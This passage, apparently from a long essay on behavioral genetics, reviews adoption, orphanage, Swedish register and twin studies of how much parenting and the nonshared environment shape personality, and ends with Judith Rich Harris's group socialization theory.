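The limits are the same if 99 families in a hundred follow a practice and one does not. So if one family in a hundred neglected its children badly enough to shift their adult personality by a full standard deviation, C would rise by only 0.01, which no existing study of adoptive siblings could tell from zero. A C close to zero therefore doesn't show that child abuse is harmless. But the table does show that a small C limits the effect of common practices. If C is 0.04, a practice that half of all parents follow consistently can move the average child by at most 0.4 standard deviations, and only if nothing else about the home matters.

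### Whether adoptive homes are too alike

Any estimate of C applies only to homes like those in the sample, and adoptive homes vary less than most. Stoolmiller (1999), in *Implications of the restricted range of family environments for estimates of heritability*, used this to explain why two kinds of study disagree. Studies that compare groups of children, such as adoptees and children who stayed in poorer homes, suggest that upbringing matters a good deal for IQ and antisocial behavior. Studies that correlate adoptive siblings suggest that it matters little. Stoolmiller argued that both can be right if the difference between a bad home and a good one matters but nearly all adoptive homes are good.

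He compared measurements of the home from two adoption studies with those for families in general and concluded that adoptive homes varied about 67% less, roughly what you would see if they all came from the better half of the population. After correcting for this, he found that the shared environment could account for as much as 50% of the variance in IQ. In a companion paper, *Correcting estimates of shared environmental variance for range restriction in adoption studies*, he applied a model of this selection to the Texas Adoption Project and estimated that its homes came from above about the 63rd percentile.

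A simple version of the correction shows what is at stake for personality. Suppose that the variance among adoptive homes is a fraction k of the variance among homes in general, and that adoptive siblings correlate at r. Then, in the general population,

C = r ÷ (k + r × (1 − k))

If r is 0.05 and k is 0.33, C is 0.14. A one-standard-deviation difference in home environment would then shift a child's personality by 0.37 standard deviations rather than 0.22, which is enough to change how one interprets the adoption studies.

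In *The Environments of Adopted and Non-adopted Youth*, McGue, Keyes and colleagues (2007) objected that Stoolmiller had relied on test manuals and separate samples, which might differ for reasons unrelated to adoption. They used similar methods to recruit 409 adoptive and 208 non-adoptive families in Minnesota, each with two adolescents. The adoptees had joined their families before age two, at just under five months on average. Parents completed clinical interviews, and family members answered questionnaires about their relationships.

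Adoptive homes did vary less in three respects. The variance was 41% lower for a combined measure of the parents' antisocial behavior and their alcohol and drug problems, 38% lower for how well the parents got along as a couple, and 18% lower for the family's socioeconomic status. But adoptive families varied about as much as the others in parental depression, and slightly more in the warmth or conflict that adolescents reported between themselves and their parents. The result for warmth and conflict matters most for the argument about parenting, since warmth is a large part of what people mean by parenting.

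According to McGue and colleagues, such selection can distort the correlation between adoptive siblings only if the homes vary less on some feature and that feature affects the children. They checked whether the two restricted features predicted delinquency, the number of drugs an adolescent had tried, and IQ. Both features predicted all three outcomes in families with biological children, but neither predicted any of them among adoptees, which suggests that much of the link in ordinary families comes from genes. Correcting for the restricted range therefore changed almost nothing.

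| Outcome in adolescence | Correlation of same-sex adoptive siblings | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Number of drugs tried | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| IQ | 0.19 | 0.20 |

This is good evidence against the larger version of Stoolmiller's claim. Even if the full 41% reduction applied to everything that affects personality, a sibling correlation of 0.05 would imply a C of only 0.08. Social workers also told the researchers that the agencies required a modest income and a criminal record check but did not explicitly screen for wealth, mental health or marital stability.

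But the test covered adolescent behavior and IQ, not adult personality, and it could correct only for features the researchers had measured. McGue and colleagues suspect that maltreatment is underrepresented in their study and in most others, and they agree with Sandra Scarr that behavioral genetics describes the broad middle class of parents. The correction also assumes that a given change in a feature of the home has the same effect at every level. If parental drug use does little harm until it becomes severe, a sample with few severe cases will show little effect, and no formula can estimate the harm of severe use from that sample. To measure that harm, researchers have to study children whose parents' drug use was severe.

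### Severe deprivation

Many studies find that adults who report a traumatic childhood score higher on neuroticism. *The Relationship Between Childhood Trauma and Adult Neuroticism*, a meta-analysis, calls the relationship robust. But parents who mistreat their children may also pass on genes for neuroticism, and anxious adults may remember their childhoods as worse than they were. Studies of children adopted from institutions provide a better test.

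Most children in the orphanages of Nicolae Ceaușescu's Romania lived in filthy conditions with too little food, little personal care and hardly any stimulation. After his regime fell, British families adopted some of them. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 of these children, who had entered Britain between the ages of two weeks and 43 months, along with 52 children adopted within the United Kingdom who had not been deprived. Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) report in *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* how the children were doing at ages 22 to 25, after assessments at 6, 11 and 15.

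The design works because the date of the regime's fall largely determined how long each child had spent in an institution, so children who stayed longer probably didn't differ from the others to begin with. The researchers split the Romanian group at six months because earlier analyses had found that problems rose sharply among children with six to twelve months of deprivation. Sixty-seven children had less than six months, including 21 who had come straight from their families, and 98 had more.

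The children with less than six months of deprivation did about as well as the British adoptees on most measures and at most ages. Those with more than six months did much worse. At six they had more symptoms of autism, more inattention and overactivity, and more disinhibited social engagement, which means being too familiar with strangers. All three differences persisted into their twenties. Many also had an IQ below 80 at six, but by adulthood this was no more common than in the other groups. The groups did not differ in emotional problems such as worry and depressed mood at six, but by their early twenties the most deprived group had three to four times the rate of the others.

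| In young adulthood | UK adoptees | Under 6 months in an institution | Over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| No qualifications beyond the school exams usually taken at 16 | 19% | 33% | 40% |
| Used mental health services between 15 and 23 | 10% | 23% | 43% |

*Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* offers an explanation for the late emotional problems in the same group. Early difficulties with attention and social behavior led to unemployment and poor friendships as the children became adults, which in turn led to depression and anxiety. An early environment can thus have effects that appear only long after the child has left it.

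The researchers could still assess 72 people from the most deprived group as adults, and 15 of them had shown none of the problems at any age.

The main alternative explanation is that the children who stayed longest were already at greater risk. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues had little information about the pregnancies, but the two Romanian groups did not differ significantly in birth weight or in the small set of genes tested. Deaths from infection in the institutions may even have left the long-stay group hardier than average. A small randomized trial in Romania also suggests that institutional care itself did lasting harm. *Association between the childhood rearing environment and general and specific psychopathology factors* (Zhou, Larsson and colleagues, 2025) describes its results for 136 two-year-olds living in institutions. Those randomly assigned to good foster care scored 0.3 standard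 deviations lower on psychiatric symptoms in adolescence than those who stayed.

Neither study measured the Big Five, although persistent worry and low mood are close to neuroticism. The orphanages deprived children of food, hygiene and stimulation as well as parents, so the results don't isolate parenting. They do show that a sufficiently bad early environment has effects that may persist even after two decades in a good home.

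The same adoptees also show how a narrow range of homes can hide an effect. In *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) note that differences between the adoptive families have so far explained little about how the children turned out, probably because nearly all the families functioned well. The length of time the children had spent without a home made a great difference to many of them, but a researcher who could compare only these adoptive families might conclude that a child's home hardly matters.

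### Children from troubled families

Most bad homes are far less extreme than a Romanian orphanage. *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations* (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied more ordinary hardship in Sweden, using national registers of people born between 1950 and 1980. The sample was 4,254 full siblings from families in which a parent had a history of psychiatric illness, suicidal behavior or crime, and in which at least one child was adopted before the age of ten while at least one stayed. The adoptive homes were much better off. About 42% of the biological parents had been convicted or suspected of a crime, compared with 5% of the adoptive parents, and 46% had received social welfare, compared with 9%.

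The adopted siblings did better as adults. About 26% of them had a criminal conviction, compared with 34% of the siblings who stayed, and 30% had a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 36%. For the men, the registers also include ratings that are closer to a measure of personality. Military psychologists interviewed almost all Swedish men at 18 and rated their emotional stability, leadership potential and suitability for service on a nine-point scale. Adopted men scored 0.75 points higher than their brothers, a little under 0.4 standard deviations.

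By the arithmetic above, a C of 0.04 would produce a gap of that size between homes two standard deviations apart. So adoptive siblings can correlate at only 0.04 while a child still benefits appreciably from moving from a troubled home to a stable one. This is a modest answer to Stoolmiller's puzzle, and it does not require the shared environment to explain half the variance.

Some of the benefit lasts well into middle age. Zhou and colleagues used hospital and crime records to follow an overlapping Swedish sample of 881 sets of siblings until they were 34 to 64 years old. They separated a general tendency toward psychiatric problems from tendencies toward particular kinds of problems. The adopted siblings scored 0.27 standard deviations lower on the general tendency and 0.26 lower on a specific tendency toward crime and substance abuse. They did not differ on the specific tendency toward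 anxiety and depression. They still had fewer diagnoses of both, because the general tendency also contributes to them.

Parents may have chosen which child to give up based on how well each seemed likely to do, and comparing siblings does not remove that bias. Liao and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at firstborn children of mothers under 21, who were probably given up because of circumstances rather than the child's character. They could not tell which advantage of the adoptive homes helped, because the adoptive families had higher incomes, more education and better health.

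### Changing personality on purpose

Heritability estimates apply only to present conditions, so they set no limit on what a new treatment could do. Glasses correct poor eyesight even though eyesight may be highly heritable. Therapy provides the best evidence that treatment can also change heritable personality traits.

*A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts, Luo and colleagues, 2017) combined 207 studies that had measured personality traits during an intervention, most often treatment for a mental health problem. Over an average of 24 weeks, the traits changed by 0.37 standard deviations. Neuroticism fell the most, and extraversion rose. People with anxiety disorders changed the most and people in treatment for substance use the least, while the type of therapy made little difference. The change also appeared in true experiments and persisted at later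 follow-ups. A change of 0.37 standard deviations is close to the gap between homes one standard deviation above and below average when C is 0.04.

The 0.37 figure may be too high. *Personality Change Through Arts Education* points out that most of the studies did not assign people to treatment at random, and that studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. People also tend to enter therapy when they feel at their worst, so some of them would have improved anyway. Depressed people describe themselves as more neurotic than they usually are, so their scores fall when the depression lifts, whether or not their lasting disposition has changed. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* notes that most of the change came in the first weeks of therapy and then leveled off, as one would expect from a passing mood.

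The changes persisted at follow-up, which is evidence against the idea that only moods changed. So is a 2009 study by Tang and colleagues that Roberts describes, in which the drop in neuroticism explained why people treated for depression did not relapse. *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults*, a more recent study, shows that such change is not confined to people whose personalities are still forming, and the patient's age may not matter much.

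The results refute the idea that heritable traits are fixed, but they do not show that anything parents ordinarily do has a comparable effect. Therapy differs from parenting, and people in therapy have usually asked to change.

### What ordinary parents already try

Defenders of the original inference can accept nearly all of this. Few of them think starvation or severe abuse has no lasting effect, and they do not need to deny that therapy works. Their claim is about ordinary parents, and they have a strong argument for it.

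Nearly all parents try to raise each of their children to be a happy, confident and responsible adult, but they put very different amounts of effort and skill into it. Some spend hours a day with their children and read books on parenting, while others are tired, short-tempered or drunk. They also differ in how strict they are. If any of these common differences had a large and dependable effect, adoptive siblings would be noticeably alike because they were raised by the same parents. They are not, so a parent who switches from one ordinary way of raising children to another should expect little change in what the child is like at 40.

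The point about universal treatments does not weaken this argument, because a parent choosing between two common styles is not choosing whether to feed or talk to the child. The fact that parents adapt to each child does not weaken it much either. A parent who is good at working out what one child needs will probably be better than average at doing so for the next, so both children should benefit even if the parent treats them quite differently.

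The argument does not rule out effective methods that hardly any parents use. If one family in a hundred had found a way to make children much less anxious, the adoption studies would not have detected it. Common practices could also have small effects. A practice that half of all parents follow could move children by 0.2 standard deviations and add only 0.01 to C. The argument also applies only to effects that a parent could predict, because strictness that steadies one child and makes another rebellious adds to E, not C.

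## What makes siblings from the same home differ

Identical twins who grow up together correlate at only about 0.48 on personality questionnaires, which leaves 52% of the variance to the non-shared environment (E). Parents could cause some of E by treating their children differently, or because the same treatment affects each child differently, but much of E has nothing to do with parents.

### What the non-shared half contains

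Part of E is random error rather than real differences in personality. By Briley and Tucker-Drob's figures, this error makes up about 22% of the variance, and removing it lowers E from 52% to 30%.

Passing states also add to E. A twin who fills in the questionnaire a month after losing a job may score unusually high on neuroticism. Reliability figures usually miss this, because a low mood affects all the answers alike. To find out how much of E lasts, researchers have to test people again. Briley and Tucker-Drob found that non-genetic influences contribute about 0.25 to the correlation between two testings by age 30. This implies that roughly a quarter of the variance is non-genetic and lasts for years, which is about half of E. Plomin likewise concludes that non-shared influences contribute about as much to change as to continuity.

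Any theory of why siblings differ has to explain that lasting quarter. In 1987 Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels listed the possible sources of E. The table adapts their list and adds passing states and chance in development.

| Source | Example | Can it make identical twins differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | A twin misreads a question | Yes |
| Passing states | A twin answers during a bad month | Yes |
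| Accidents and illnesses | One twin has a serious car crash | Yes |
| Chance in development | The twins' brains wire up slightly differently | Yes |
| Treatment by parents | The mother prefers one twin | Yes |
| Treatment by siblings | One twin leads and the other follows | Yes |
| Friends and teachers | The twins are in different classes | Yes |
| Birth order and sex | The eldest looks after the others | No |

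Identical twins are born minutes apart, so none of the 52% can come from birth order or from being different ages when something happens to the family, such as a divorce when one child is four and another is twelve. These are further reasons for ordinary siblings to differ, but identical twins differ a great deal without them.

### The search for causes

David Rowe and Plomin coined the term "nonshared environment" in 1981. Plomin and Daniels's 1987 article, *Why are children in the same family so different from one another?*, turned it into a research program. The journal printed the article with 32 commentaries. According to Plomin, none of the commentators disputed that children from one family are very different, but they disagreed widely about why.

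Plomin and Daniels set out what a researcher must show to prove that parents contribute to these differences. Parents must treat their children differently, the differences in treatment must correlate with differences in how the children turn out, and the correlation must remain after the researcher controls for genes. Without that control, a mother might seem to have shaped a child by being warmer to them, when she was warmer only because the child was easier from birth.

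In 2000 Eric Turkheimer and Mary Waldron reviewed 43 studies that had measured differences between siblings' environments and compared them with differences in outcomes. According to Turkheimer's summary, the nonshared environment accounted for more than 50% of the variance in outcomes, but the measured differences explained a median of less than 2%.

He attributes the gap to the difference between events and their effects. Plomin and Daniels had proposed that events only one sibling experiences, like a car crash, would explain E, but the review found that they explain very little of it.

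If thirteen unrelated influences each explained 2% of the variance, together they would account for the whole quarter of the variance that lasts, so a low median doesn't by itself show that the search has failed.

But measured influences do not seem to add up in this way, at least for behavior problems. Gidziela, Malanchini and colleagues analyzed data on 4,000 pairs of twins followed from preschool to adulthood. Plomin reports that parents' ratings of many features of the environment, at three stages of childhood, together predicted 0.2% of the non-shared variance in the problems the twins reported at 21. *What clinicians should know about the contribution of modern behavioral genetics*, a review of research on psychiatric problems, concludes that three decades of searching have found little.

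*Differences in Parenting Behavior are Systematic Sources of the Non-shared Environment*, however, argues that differences in parenting do explain part of E for behavior problems. Plomin replies that the effects it reports are modest and disappear when different people rate the parenting and the behavior. A parent who is annoyed with one twin may describe both the twin and their relationship more negatively, and the two ratings will then correlate even if the parenting had no effect.

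### The gloomy prospect

Plomin and Daniels had foreseen that the search might fail. They wrote that one "gloomy prospect" was that the important influences might be "unsystematic, idiosyncratic, or serendipitous events," which would probably be a dead end for research. They thought it made sense to look for systematic causes first. Thirteen years later, Turkheimer declared that the gloomy prospect was true.

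Turkheimer argues that people develop through a long chain of interactions, in which each experience depends on what the person is already like and changes which experiences come next. Suppose a family with twin girls moves to a new town. One girl happens to sit beside a keen actor on the first day of school, joins the drama club and becomes more outgoing. The other sits beside someone unfriendly and spends the year reading. The move affected both girls, but a researcher who recorded only which families had moved would find no consistent effect on extraversion. He expects studies of such a process to find small effects that vary from one study to the next.

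Plomin had urged researchers to give up on explanations that apply to a whole family, such as its income, because siblings turn out so differently. Turkheimer answers that if the effects of all experiences are unsystematic, what siblings share may still affect them. A father's temper, for example, could change both his children's lives without making them more alike. Turkheimer is right that the sibling correlations cannot rule this out, but even if it is true, the father could not know in advance how his temper would affect either child.

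The gloomy prospect is hard to test, since a failure to find causes could also mean that researchers measured the wrong things or measured them badly. Some indirect evidence comes from Kenneth Kendler and Lisa Halberstadt's interviews with pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had had major depression. Only one pair attributed the difference to a single event, a motorcycle accident in adolescence. Dramatic accidents are therefore unlikely to explain much of E, and Plomin suggests that E may come from many small influences, as heritability does. Small environmental influences would be harder to find than genes, because researchers have no environmental equivalent of the genome to search.

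A cause can have a dependable average effect even when the outcome for one person is unpredictable. The epidemiologist Davey Smith (2011) gives the example of Winnie, who lit a cigarette from the candles on her hundredth birthday cake after 93 years of smoking. Nobody could have predicted her survival, yet smoking is a major cause of lung cancer. Parenting could in principle also have a real average effect that would be little help in predicting how any one child turns out.

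### Chance without different experiences

Siblings might differ even if nothing different ever happened to them. Nobody can raise two children in identical conditions, but biologists can come close with animals. The Amazon molly is a small fish that reproduces without sex, so a mother's offspring are genetically identical, and they need no care from her. Laskowski and colleagues raised newborn mollies under the same conditions, each in its own tank, and tracked how fast they swam.

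According to Plomin, the fish differed reliably in swimming speed on their first day, and those differences predicted their speed ten weeks later. Neither genes, parental care, nor the company of other fish could explain the differences.

Something before birth, such as a better position inside the mother, might have set the fish apart, but experiments on mice make this less likely as a general explanation. Researchers split mouse embryos to make identical twins, then implanted some pairs in one foster mother and divided other pairs between two. Twins that developed in the same womb were no more alike than twins in separate wombs.

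The remaining candidate is chance inside the body. Cells copy DNA with occasional errors, and growing nerve cells do not all connect in the same way. Identical twins differ on average by about five mutations that arose early in development. They also differ in methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. Across hundreds of thousands of places in the genome, the average correlation between identical twins in these marks is just 0.14. Two training runs of a language model that differ only in their random starting numbers likewise produce different models.

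Plomin now thinks that such internal processes may cause much of E, and *Nurture and Nonshared Environment in Cognitive Development* (2025) proposes the same for adult mental abilities. The animal experiments show that lasting differences can arise this way, but not how much of the human variance does, and swimming speed is a very different trait from conscientiousness. If chance in development accounts for most of the lasting quarter, parents, friends and everything else account for little of it.

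### Identical twins whose mothers felt differently about them

The most direct way to test different treatment by parents is to find identical twins whom a parent treated differently and see whether they turned out differently. In this twin-differences design, the researcher subtracts one twin's scores from the other's:

difference in personality = b × difference in parenting + everything else

The subtraction removes everything the twins share, including their genes, their parents' income and their neighborhood. The coefficient b then estimates how much personality changes with parenting, unless something else that differs between the twins affects both.

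*Parenting in Childhood Predicts Personality in Early Adulthood* (Wertz, Moffitt and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to 2,232 British twins from 1,116 families. When the twins were five and again at ten, an interviewer asked each mother to talk about each child for five minutes. Two trained raters, who knew nothing else about the family, scored her warmth and her dissatisfaction with the child. One mother called her child "my ray of sunshine," while another said she wished she had never had hers. The researchers combined the scores from both ages into one measure of affection.

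When the twins were 18, 93% of the sample still took part. A different interviewer, who had not seen the earlier data, visited each twin and then rated that twin on 27 adjectives, such as "curious," "diligent" and "tense." The mothers' feelings about the twins therefore could not directly influence the ratings, which avoids the problem Plomin found in earlier studies.

The table shows the change in each trait, in standard deviations, associated with one standard deviation more affection. The identical-twin results come from about 575 pairs, and their 95% confidence intervals are in parentheses. In the last column, the personality ratings come from people who knew the twins well, mostly mothers and co-twins, rather than from the interviewers.

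| Trait | All twins, as individuals | Within fraternal pairs | Within identical pairs | Within identical pairs, rated by family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) | 0.10 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) | 0.23 |
| Extraversion | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) | −0.08 |
| Agreeableness | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.23) | 0.18 |
| Neuroticism | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.03 (−0.12 to 0.08) | 0.01 |

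The twin who had received more affection was more open, conscientious and agreeable at 18. The differences in extraversion and neuroticism were not significant, but this is weak evidence of no effect, because the interval for neuroticism includes an effect as large as the one for openness. The larger family-rated effects for conscientiousness and agreeableness may be partly due to mothers still preferring the same twin.

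Wertz and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Maltreatment.** Adjusting for physical or sexual abuse changed nothing. When the researchers excluded the 147 families with any evidence of it, conscientiousness barely moved, at 0.12. Openness fell to 0.09 and agreeableness to 0.07, and neither was still statistically significant.
- **The child's influence on the mother.** Within identical pairs, mothers were much less affectionate toward the twin with more behavior problems at five. Adjusting for behavioral and emotional problems at that age still left coefficients of 0.10 for openness, 0.12 for conscientiousness and 0.15 for agreeableness.
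- **Support at 18.** An affectionate mother may simply have remained affectionate. Adjusting for how much support the twins felt they had from their family at 18 made almost no difference.

The second of these checks is the least complete because it covers only problems visible by age five, while half of the affection measure dates from age ten. If one twin became careless at eight and this frustrated the mother, the carelessness could explain both her lower affection for that twin at ten and the twin's lower conscientiousness at 18.

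The measurements have limits too. The personality scales were brief, and one interviewer rated each twin after a single visit. Reliability was only 0.55 for neuroticism and about two-thirds for openness and agreeableness, and the interviewers' ratings correlated with the family's ratings at 0.23 to 0.37. The study covered mothers but not fathers, and affection but not discipline. Most 18-year-olds are still in close contact with their parents, so the results cannot show whether the effect lasts to age 40.

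Speaking warmly about a child is also different from treating the child warmly. The supplement to *Parenting in Childhood Predicts Personality in Early Adulthood* reports a correlation of 0.42 between the speech measure and observers' ratings of how warmly mothers behaved during home visits. But the observers scored each mother's behavior toward both twins together, so their ratings cannot confirm that mothers who spoke more warmly of one twin also treated that twin better.

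The effect, if it is real, explains very little of E. Identical twins correlated at 0.53 on affection, so differences within pairs made up 47% of its variance. With a coefficient of 0.13, those differences account for 0.13² × 0.47, or about 0.8%, of the variance in conscientiousness. This is consistent with the median of under 2% that Turkheimer and Waldron found.

The true effect could be larger than the estimate, because subtracting one twin's score from the other's removes much of the real variation in affection but none of the measurement error. If the measure had a reliability of 0.75, real differences within identical pairs would make up only 0.75 − 0.53 = 0.22 of its variance, less than half of the observed 0.47. The true coefficient would then be about 0.28, which would be large enough to deserve a parent's attention but would still explain only about 1.7% of the variance.

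Wertz and colleagues argue that their findings count against the idea that non-shared influences are entirely random. The findings count only against that extreme version, because, as the researchers note, specific influences explain small portions of the differences between identical twins. They compare these influences to single genetic variants, each of which has a tiny effect.

The results are also compatible with the adoption studies. The correlations for affection were 0.53 in identical twins and 0.37 in fraternal twins, which by Falconer's formula gives a shared-environment share (C) of 0.21. If affection has the same effect when both children receive it, it would add only about 0.4% (0.13² × 0.21) to C for conscientiousness, which is too little for any adoption study to detect.

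But the design cannot show that affection has the same effect when both twins receive it. A twin may suffer from being less favored rather than from a lack of affection. In that case, a mother would change nothing by becoming warmer toward both twins, but she might make them more alike by treating them more equally.

### Studies that found less

Hedrih (2022), in *Twins study finds no appreciable effect of parenting on motivation*, describes a German study by Michael Grätz, Volker Lang and Martin Diewald that reached a more negative conclusion. They followed 756 pairs of twins, aged 10 to 12 at the start, for about two years. They measured six "non-cognitive skills" instead of the Big Five: motivation to attend school, motivation to learn, confidence in one's schoolwork, belief that one can reach one's goals, self-esteem, and a sense of control over one's life.

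Parental warmth had small positive effects on some of these skills, though not consistently on the same ones in identical and fraternal twins. After the researchers controlled for intelligence, birth weight and the children's earlier skills, only the effect on self-esteem in fraternal twins remained. Fraternal twins differ genetically, so even that effect may not come from parenting. Parental control, shared activities such as reading or visiting exhibitions, and extracurricular activities had no appreciable effect.

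This test is stricter than the British one in some respects, but also narrower. Controlling for a child's earlier skills removes any effect that warmth had already had by the age of 10 to 12. The study therefore measures only the additional effect over two years, which could be tiny even if ten years of affection had mattered. It gives parents of early adolescents little reason to expect much from changing their parenting style, but it is consistent with an effect that builds up throughout childhood.

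Evidence from twins followed into adulthood points mainly to genes. *Why does perceived parenting in adolescence predict maladaptive personality in adulthood?* (2025) reports a Minnesota study of 1,094 twin pairs. When the twins were 14, they and their parents described the parenting in the home. At 24 or 34, the twins completed a questionnaire about maladaptive traits, the kind clinicians use to describe personality disorders. Many aspects of parenting that the twins reported at 14 predicted these traits a decade or two later.

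The researchers then divided the link into genetic and environmental parts. They estimated the genetic correlations, which measure how much the genes that affect one characteristic also affect the other, at 0.22 to 0.55. The non-shared environmental correlations were only 0.10 to 0.15.

Children's genes can affect both how their parents treat them and how they describe that treatment. An irritable 14-year-old may quarrel more with her mother, remember the quarrels more bitterly, and grow into an irritable adult whatever her mother does. *Maternal parenting and the development of adolescent self‐esteem* cites a meta-analysis in which genetic differences accounted for about 26% of the variance in how warm children said their parents were, and the non-shared environment for about 34%.

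Suppose, as a rough illustration, that genes account for 26% of the variance in perceived warmth and 45% in an adult trait, while the non-shared environment accounts for 34% and 55%, respectively. A genetic correlation of 0.40 then contributes 0.40 × √(0.26 × 0.45) = 0.14 to the correlation between warmth and the trait. A non-shared environmental correlation of 0.12 contributes 0.12 × √(0.34 × 0.55) = 0.05. Leaving the shared environment aside, genes would account for nearly three-quarters of the correlation.

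The British and Minnesota results are more alike than the papers' titles suggest. On the same scale, the three significant coefficients from Wertz and colleagues correspond to correlations of about 0.09 to 0.11 within identical pairs, close to the Minnesota figures of 0.10 to 0.15. The Minnesota figures may slightly overstate parenting's effect, because each twin described both the parenting and their own adult personality. A twin who tends to see the worst in things would report a colder mother at 14 and more troublesome traits at 34, even if the mother had treated both twins alike.

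## Harris's case against the nurture assumption, and the replies

Judith Rich Harris thought she could explain the half of the variation in personality that neither genes nor a shared home accounts for. She wrote college textbooks on child development, had no doctorate or academic post, and until 1994 told her readers that the family is the most important influence on a child. Then she reexamined the evidence and changed her mind. In *Where Is the Child's Environment?*, Harris (1995) concluded that parents' behavior has no effect on what their children are like as adults, at least within the range of families researchers have studied. Her 1998 book, *The Nurture Assumption*, made the argument famous. Its title is her name for the belief that parenting is the main environmental influence on personality.

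Harris started from a 1983 review by Eleanor Maccoby and John Martin, who had found only weak links between how parents behave and how children turn out. They suggested that either parents' behavior has no effect or the parts that matter vary greatly between children in the same family. Most psychologists looked for differences within families, while Harris argued that parents' behavior has no effect. She claimed that if you left children in their homes, schools and neighborhoods but swapped their parents, they would grow into the same sort of adults. She still thought that children need parents and that babies need to form an attachment to somebody.

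Her argument has four steps:

1. Links between parents' behavior and children's personalities do not show that parents cause them.
2. Growing up in the same home explains little of the variance in adult personality, and different treatment within the home does not explain the rest.
3. Children learn separately how to behave in each setting.
4. The behavior they keep as adults is what they learn outside the home, among other children.

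### Other reasons why parents and children go together

Genes explain part of the resemblance between parents and children, and children's behavior affects how their parents treat them. In *Socialization, Personality Development, and the Child's Environments*, Harris (2000) adds three other sources of misleading correlations.

One problem, which Plomin found in research on twins, is relying on the same person to report both the parenting and the child's behavior. When Alison Pike and colleagues compared one family member's account of the parenting with another's account of the adolescent's misbehavior, the two hardly correlated.

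Shared culture can also produce a correlation between parenting and how children turn out. Asian American parents tend to be stricter than white American parents, and their children do better at school. A researcher who pooled the two groups could conclude that strictness produces good grades, but the correlation might arise because families in each group share child-rearing customs and attitudes to schoolwork.

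The third is the setting in which researchers measure behavior. In 1997 one issue of a medical journal carried two studies of spanking that seemed to conflict. Murray Straus and colleagues found that children whose mothers often spanked them became more aggressive over two years, while Marjorie Gunnoe and Carrie Mariner found no overall increase. Straus had asked mothers how the children behaved, and Gunnoe and Mariner had asked children how often they got into fights at school. Harris concludes that spanking affects behavior only at home. The comparison is suggestive, but the studies also differed in who answered the questions.

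Harris can't establish step 2 from the small shared-environment effect (C) alone, because parents might shape each child differently. She uses birth order as a test. Firstborns have inexperienced parents to themselves for a year or more and then have to share them, and none of this depends on the child's genes. Judy Dunn and Robert Plomin reported that two-thirds of the American and British mothers they studied admitted loving one child more, and that over 80% of those mothers favored the younger. Yet birth order has no consistent effect on adult personality. Cécile Ernst and Jules Angst reached this conclusion from their own study of 7,582 young adults and a survey of earlier research.

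This is a stronger test than it may look. By Dunn and Plomin's figures, about 55% of mothers favor the younger child and 11% the older. If being the favorite raised a trait by 0.2 standard deviations, younger siblings would average about 0.09 higher, which a study of several thousand people could detect. Favoritism could still have an effect if some advantage of being born first canceled it out. The study of British twins whose mothers spoke more warmly of one than the other is evidence that favoritism does have an effect, though a small one.

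### Learning bound to its setting

Harris considered step 3 the most novel part of her theory. She argued that children carry what they learn at home into the rest of their lives only when it proves useful there, and that young children start out cautious about applying old lessons in new places. Psychologists had generally assumed that what children learn at home does carry over. In experiments by Carolyn Rovee-Collier, six-month-old babies learned to kick a foot to make a mobile move. If the cloth around the playpen was a different color the next day, they stared at the mobile as if they had never seen it. With the original cloth, they still remembered what to do as long as two weeks later.

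Harris's main example is the child of immigrants, who speaks her parents' language at home and learns the local one from other children. By first or second grade she is competent in both and switches between them without mixing them up. As she gets older she becomes reluctant to use her parents' language even at home, and as an adult she has the accent of her childhood friends. Harris thinks children likewise learn one set of social habits for home and another for outside, and that the outside set lasts.

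Children can even acquire a language that no adult around them speaks. The linguist Derek Bickerton interviewed people whose parents had come to Hawaii from many countries to work on sugar plantations. The parents communicated in a pidgin, a makeshift speech without prepositions or regular word order. Their children developed it into a complete language, and Bickerton could not tell from the children's speech where their parents had come from.

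These cases show convincingly that children can keep two sets of habits apart and that other children can matter more than parents. They are weaker evidence about personality, because a child has to adopt the local language to take part, but an anxious child can live among calm ones without becoming calm.

Harris also cites evidence closer to personality. Thomas Dishion and colleagues observed how hostile or bossy school-age children were with their parents and with their peers, and found a correlation of only 0.19 between the two. The true correlation is probably higher, because observers catch only a small sample of a child's behavior. In another study, parents judged the older of two siblings to be more aggressive, but teachers saw no difference.

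People are still fairly consistent across settings, which Harris attributes to their genes, since these are the same in every setting. A study of infant twins supports her. Genes accounted for why some babies were shy in every situation, while the environment mostly accounted for why a baby was shyer in some situations than in others.

### What children learn from one another

Harris called her own explanation group socialization theory. She proposed that children sort people into categories such as children and adults, or boys and girls, decide which they belong to, and adopt the behavior of that group. Copying their parents would not work, because adults are allowed to do many things that children are not. Most children in a group have learned similar customs at home, so culture usually passes from a group of parents to a group of children, which makes it look as if each child learned it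 from her own parents.

This explains how children become alike, which Harris calls socialization. She attributes the differences that also develop between them to status and roles within the group. Some children have more status than others, and groups give their members roles, such as the clown or the brain. Even identical twins in the same group can end up with different ranks and reputations, and Harris predicted that such differences, if they lasted, would permanently affect personality.

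Harris later told Scientific American that her theory had explained socialization well but was incomplete. In her 2006 book, *No Two Alike*, she tries to fill the gap by explaining how the environment makes people differ, as Metapsychology's review notes. She proposes that the mind has three separate systems for learning from other people: one for tracking relationships with particular individuals, one for learning the group's customs, and one for working out one's own standing and how best to compete.

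Harris uses the status system to explain why identical twins raised together differ in personality. People who know a pair of twins learn to tell them apart and treat each as an individual. If classmates happen to choose one twin as captain, she may come to see herself as a leader and act like one, while her sister finds some other way to stand out. A small accident could thus lead to a lasting difference between twins who have the same genes and parents.

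### Zero as the starting point

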